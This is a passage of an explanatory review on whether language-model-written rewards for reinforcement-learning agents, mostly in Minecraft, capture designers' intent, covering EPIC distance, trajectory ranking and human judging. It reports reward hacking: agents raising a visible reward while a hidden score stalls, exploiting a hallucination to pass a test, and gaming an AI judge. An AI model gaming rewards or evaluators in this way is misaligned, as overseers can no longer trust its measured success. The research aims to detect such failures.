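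|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer | Other methods catch up, or the agent drifts towards whatever earns the most reward | The agent keeps doing what the designer wants |
| Take the human-written success test out of training | The agent does part of the task, or something else | People who watch the agent still judge that it does the task |
| Change the wish but not the world | The agent behaves much as before | The agent follows the new wish, including what it rules out |
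| Add situations nobody described | Good behaviour is a matter of luck | The agent does what the designer would choose |

### Evidence on the four changes

DECKARD's recipe guesses sped up learning without changing the finished agent's success rate, as expected from exploration shaping over longer training. Drift is harder to find in published results, because many runs are short and some papers report only the best version of each agent. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, choose between pairs of Minecraft screenshots, and trained a reward on those choices. Agents trained with this reward milked a cow in 95% of test episodes, compared with 38% for agents with a human-written dense reward. But each figure comes from the best saved versions of three agents, tested for five episodes each, so an agent that later got worse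 would have the same score.

The evidence of drift is clearer for rewards written by people. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small grid games in which the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. Reinforcement learning raised the visible reward of language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. For rewards written by language models, an obvious experiment would be to train Auto MC-Reward's cow agents ten times as long and see whether they start to avoid cows, as the calculation from the published code predicts. Nobody seems to have reported trying this.

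Auto MC-Reward can't show what happens without a success test written by a human, because the prompt contains one and GPT-4 writes it into the reward. Motif and ELLM come closer, because their agents made progress without any reward from the game, but both measured success with something the game already counted. A stricter test would use a task where code can't check for success and have people judge the result.

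Motif's steering results are the main evidence on whether agents change their behavior when the designer's request changes. ONI's agents also avoided what their prompts ruled out, with some help from worked examples. In a similar experiment for reward code, researchers could ask GPT-4 for two rewards for finding diamonds, with only one request saying that the pickaxe should stay usable. Both programs would be able to read the pickaxe's condition. If the code reflects the request, the two agents should wear out their pickaxes by different amounts, even if they find the same number of diamonds. No such experiment appears to have been published yet.

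Motif's agents discovered hallucination by accident, a situation nobody had described, and used it to pass the Oracle test. A planned test would choose new situations beforehand and keep them out of the prompts.

### Two rewards that differ only near lava

Suppose a designer wants an agent to reach a diamond and survive, and a language model proposes two rewards. One gives 1 for reaching the diamond, and the other also subtracts 5 for dying. On maps without lava or other dangers, both rewards give the same total in every episode, so even a perfect success rate on those maps is not evidence that one reward captures what the designer wanted better than the other.

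Now take a map with two routes. A tunnel of 20 steps runs past lava, and the agent has a 10% chance of falling in at step 10. A detour of 60 steps is safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the routes are worth:

| Reward | Tunnel | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the diamond | 0.9 · 0.99²⁰ = 0.74 | 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 |
| 1 for the diamond, −5 for dying | 0.74 − 0.1 · 5 · 0.99¹⁰ = 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 1 for the diamond, −1 for dying | 0.74 − 0.1 · 1 · 0.99¹⁰ = 0.65 | 0.55 |

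An agent that maximises the reward for the diamond alone takes the tunnel, and one that also loses 5 for dying takes the detour. The last row shows that a penalty for dying can be too small to change the route. On this map it has to be larger than about 2.1. Auto MC-Reward's formula penalises dying about as much as it rewards reaching the diamond, so even with a correct death penalty, the highest-reward route on this map would run past the lava.

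Not every map with lava distinguishes between the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, delay reduces a route's value less. The tunnel is then worth 0.88 and the detour 0.94 under the reward for the diamond alone, so the detour is the better route under both rewards. The designer therefore has to work out the best route under each proposed reward and look for maps where the routes differ. The designer can then say which route is right before anyone trains an agent.

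Some researchers have automated parts of this. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method by He and Dragan in which a person proposes a reward, the system looks for an unusual environment where that reward fails, and the person revises the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) deals with the case where nobody has revised the reward. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a grid with grass, dirt and a target, and the robot later encounters lava.

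The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the world the designer had in mind. Many possible goals fit that evidence, including some that heavily penalize lava, so a robot that plans cautiously across all of them avoids lava. In the experiments, the robot did so even without a ready-made lava detector.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. If it trains only on maps without lava, the penalty of 5 never applies, and the network doesn't learn to avoid lava. If the diamond is also always at the end of the shortest tunnel, the agent may learn to take the shortest tunnel. On the lava map it could then go the wrong way, even though the detour would earn more reward. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training their diamond agents in caves that contained lava.

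When an agent walks into lava, either the reward or the choice of training maps may be at fault. Using the reward to score recordings of the route into the lava and a detour around it would help show which. If the detour gets the higher total, the reward is right about this case and the agent needs more varied training.

The agent may also just lack skill. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the lava moves between episodes. The maximum score is about 40, and GPT-5-mini averaged −34 when it played the game directly. In one published episode it went around the lava, and in another it tried to but misjudged where the gap was.

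An agent can also behave well for the wrong reason. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum hidden score in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being interrupted, but its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to pick up. A network trained by PPO produces no written reasoning, so researchers could easily miss a mistake like this.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

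Watching a trained agent is an unreliable way to judge a reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, so its behavior looks perfect. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

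Their alternative, the EPIC distance, compares two reward functions directly. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping, since this doesn't change which policy is best. It replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two versions of C over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

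D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Doubling a reward doesn't affect it.

If a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, the adjustment just subtracts a constant, so ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare rewards from an image-and-text model with hand-written goals.

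The shortcut also applies to the lava example. Suppose a map has one diamond square, one lava square and eight squares of plain rock, and the coverage distribution gives equal weight to entering each. One reward gives 1 for the diamond and 0 elsewhere, and the other also subtracts 5 for lava. Their correlation is about 0.30, so the distance is √(0.70 / 2) = 0.59. If the distribution leaves out the lava square, the rewards are identical on the remaining squares and the distance is 0.

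Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards with the same best route across a small grid, although only one penalizes falling off a cliff. The distance between these rewards is 0.27, and their best routes differ once the ground is slippery. The distance also predicted how well agents would do in a maze. A reward learned from comparisons was 0.07 away from the true one, and agents trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from expert play were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and new agents trained on them did badly. The agents trained alongside those two rewards while they were being learned had done well, so a reward that works for one agent may not work for another.

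EPIC is hard to use in Minecraft mainly because it needs a second reward for comparison. A designer who had already written down the true reward, including the value of a working pickaxe, would not need GPT-4 to write one. EPIC can still show whether two proposed rewards disagree. Reward code like Auto MC-Reward's also uses the agent's past positions, so the state would have to include that history.

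The measured distance between two rewards also depends on the moves used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one hidden spot that gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with moves from random play and practically zero with expert moves. A mixture of the two reached the spot more often and raised the distance to 0.397. A narrow collection of moves therefore tends to miss exploits that agents discover only after long training.

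A small distance guarantees a limit on how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. In the ten-square example with a discount factor of 0.99, it would allow a loss of at least about 3,000 under the reward for the diamond alone, although no policy can earn more than 100. A large distance may still do no harm in a particular world.

### Asking people to rank episodes

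People who can't write down their true reward can often say which of two episodes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such choices into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (a trajectory is the record of an episode). For each pair that a person has ranked, they check which episode has the higher total reward, and compute

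(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

An agent plays four episodes in which it searches for diamonds. In A it reaches the ore with a working pickaxe, in B it reaches the ore with a worn-out one, in C it survives without finding any, and in D it dies. A designer who ranks the episodes A, B, C, D from best to worst has made six pairwise comparisons.

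| Reward | Its ranking | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for success only | A = B, then C = D | 4 / √(6 · 4) = 0.82 |
| Pays for success and penalises death | A = B, then C, then D | 5 / √(6 · 5) = 0.91 |
| Pays more for wandering than for success | C, then A = B, then D | (3 − 2) / √(6 · 5) = 0.18 |

The coefficient shows the problem with the reward for wandering without any training. But a reward that ignores the state of the pickaxe still scores 0.91, which looks excellent. A designer who cares about the pickaxe should check which pairs the reward gets wrong as well as the overall score.

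The method also works when outcomes are uncertain. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, the reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0, although most people would presumably prefer the parked car.

In one study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often when they had access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The task was a small grid game about eating and drinking, far simpler than Minecraft. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the episodes have the same distribution of starting states. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), defines the coefficient for a reward and a discount factor together. In the lava example, changing only the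 discount factor reversed the ranking of the two routes.

Rankings cover only the episodes people have watched, so they miss any exploit that no agent has found yet. Watching is also slow, since a diamond episode can last 50 minutes. Viewers may still miss details, such as a pickaxe that is nearly broken. Designers could make each comparison more informative by including episodes from agents that trained for a long time on the reward, along with a few deliberate attempts to exploit it. Researchers could try this on Auto MC-Reward's programs using only recorded play and the published code.

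### Tasks that only people can judge

BASALT is a set of four Minecraft tasks, each with a short description and no reward: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning up animals, and building a house. *BEDD* (2023) explains that in the house task, the agent starts in a village with building materials and has to build a house in the style of the others without damaging the village. A program could count blocks, but it would be hard to write one that recognises a house in the right style.

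*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition in which 63 teams entered agents for these tasks. Paid judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that did better. A rating system turned their choices into scores.

| Player | House | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.28 and 2.34 | 2.17 and 2.43 |
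| GoUp, the winning team | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Imitation of human play | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp combined hand-written scripts with networks that recognise animals and other targets. KAIROS learned a reward from people's choices between videos, using the same formula as Motif, and KABasalt aimed to do something similar. These two scored slightly lower on average than the agent that only imitated human play.

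These two teams used preferences that came directly from people, so they probably didn't score low mainly because they misunderstood what people want. Each team had at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training, and KABasalt struggled to get reinforcement learning to work with the VPT network at all. An agent trained on a language model's reward could score low on BASALT for the same reasons, even if the reward matched what people want.

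Apparently no one has published an experiment that trained agents on the BASALT tasks with a language model's reward and had people judge the results. The closest work uses models as judges. Fan and colleagues had people label 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at simple creative tasks, and MineCLIP's classifications agreed closely with those labels. The agreement was positive but less reliable on video clips of harder tasks, such as building a house or a farm.

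*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) shows a risk of evaluating agents without human judges. Agents were trained to dig a hole, a task without a success test, using either MineCLIP's reward or a new one. When both groups were scored with MineCLIP, the agents trained on MineCLIP's reward scored higher. The comparison is circular, because an agent that had learned to exploit a quirk of MineCLIP would also score well.

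Newer AI judges agree well with people. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023, revised for a 2025 conference) uses GPT-4o to write criteria for each Minecraft task and score videos of agents on six aspects of their play. GPT-4o's assessments matched people's 91.5% of the time. The software can also give these scores to an agent as rewards, but GPT-4o might agree with people less often once an agent trains to raise its scores.

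Judging a task like the village house also requires seeing how it was done, since a finished house doesn't show whether the builder tore down a neighbour's. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could match videos with written descriptions, and a few of its Minecraft videos came from BASALT. GPT-4o recognised objects well but had trouble with the order of actions in longer videos. Wybitul and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 weren't ready to supervise such tasks. Today's models are much stronger, so the test is worth repeating.

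Some researchers avoid human judges by making success easier to check with code. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* counts the waterfall task as a success if the agent has placed the water and the waterfall is in view in the last frame. This makes comparisons fair, but a dull picture of a small waterfall passes as easily as a good picture, so the test no longer measures picture quality, the part of the task that required judgement.

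### Treating written rewards as hypotheses

KABasalt's difficulties show that an agent's failure may reveal little about its reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) studies when a trial with an agent is informative. It treats each generated reward as a hypothesis that may be useful at one stage of training and not at another.

At several points during training, RHyVE makes one copy of the agent for each candidate reward, usually three. Each copy trains briefly with its own candidate, and the system scores the copies with the same success measure, which people supply. It repeats the comparison and accepts a winner only if the result is stable and the margin is clear. If one reward keeps winning, the agent trains with it throughout. If a different reward wins reliably later on, the agent switches to it. If the results remain unclear, the system doesn't switch.

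Wu and colleagues' main experiment compared three hand-written rewards on a simulated robot arm. At the earliest checkpoint, no comparison gave a reliable winner. At a later checkpoint, the same reward won every comparison when trials lasted 100 updates, but a different one won every time when they lasted 400. Even a perfectly consistent result can therefore depend on how long the trial lasts.

Agents that began with a dense reward and soon switched to one closer to the real task averaged a peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for agents that used the second reward from the start. With eight runs each, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305). By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.163 with the switch and 0.022 without it. When the agents without a switch received extra training to match the amount used in the trials, their peak rose to 0.339, but they still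 ended at 0.019.

The team also tested two sets of rewards written by language models. Switching raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the other. For the second set, one table gives the schedule chosen in advance a score of 0.298 on new runs and another gives it 0.125, so that result is hard to interpret. No schedule was best for every set. The method also became less reliable with more candidates, picking the best of ten only half the time.

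RHyVE tests whether a reward helps an agent do better on a success measure that people have already defined, so it would accept a reward that ignores the pickaxe if the measure ignored it too. Its results fit exploration shaping well, since a dense reward can help early in training and be unhelpful later. They also mean that a designer shouldn't reject a reward just because an agent can't learn from it early in training. The same trials could test whether a reward captures the designer's intent if they used people's rankings of the copies' episodes instead of the success measure.

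### When better exploration is enough

Many users could reply that intent is the wrong standard. A user may want an agent to find diamonds, trust the success test, and plan to run the agent only in worlds like those it trained in. That user needs only a reward that trains the agent to find diamonds, and can discard it after training because the finished agent doesn't use it. The user cares about the final success rate and the cost of training, and tests for intent add to that cost because people have to design maps and watch episodes.

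*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If the agent never leaves that environment, such a reward may be enough. In DECKARD, the game registers whether the agent has obtained an item, so it matters little whether Codex's output reflected the reasons a player would want a stone pickaxe.

The reply holds only if the success test covers everything the user cares about. It fails when the user gets an agent with a worn-out pickaxe, when an agent is moved from lava-free maps to a cave full of lava, or, as the cow example suggests, when the reward is reused for a much longer run. A user who wants a house that suits the village has no coded test for that, so either the reward has to reflect that wish or people have to keep judging the houses.
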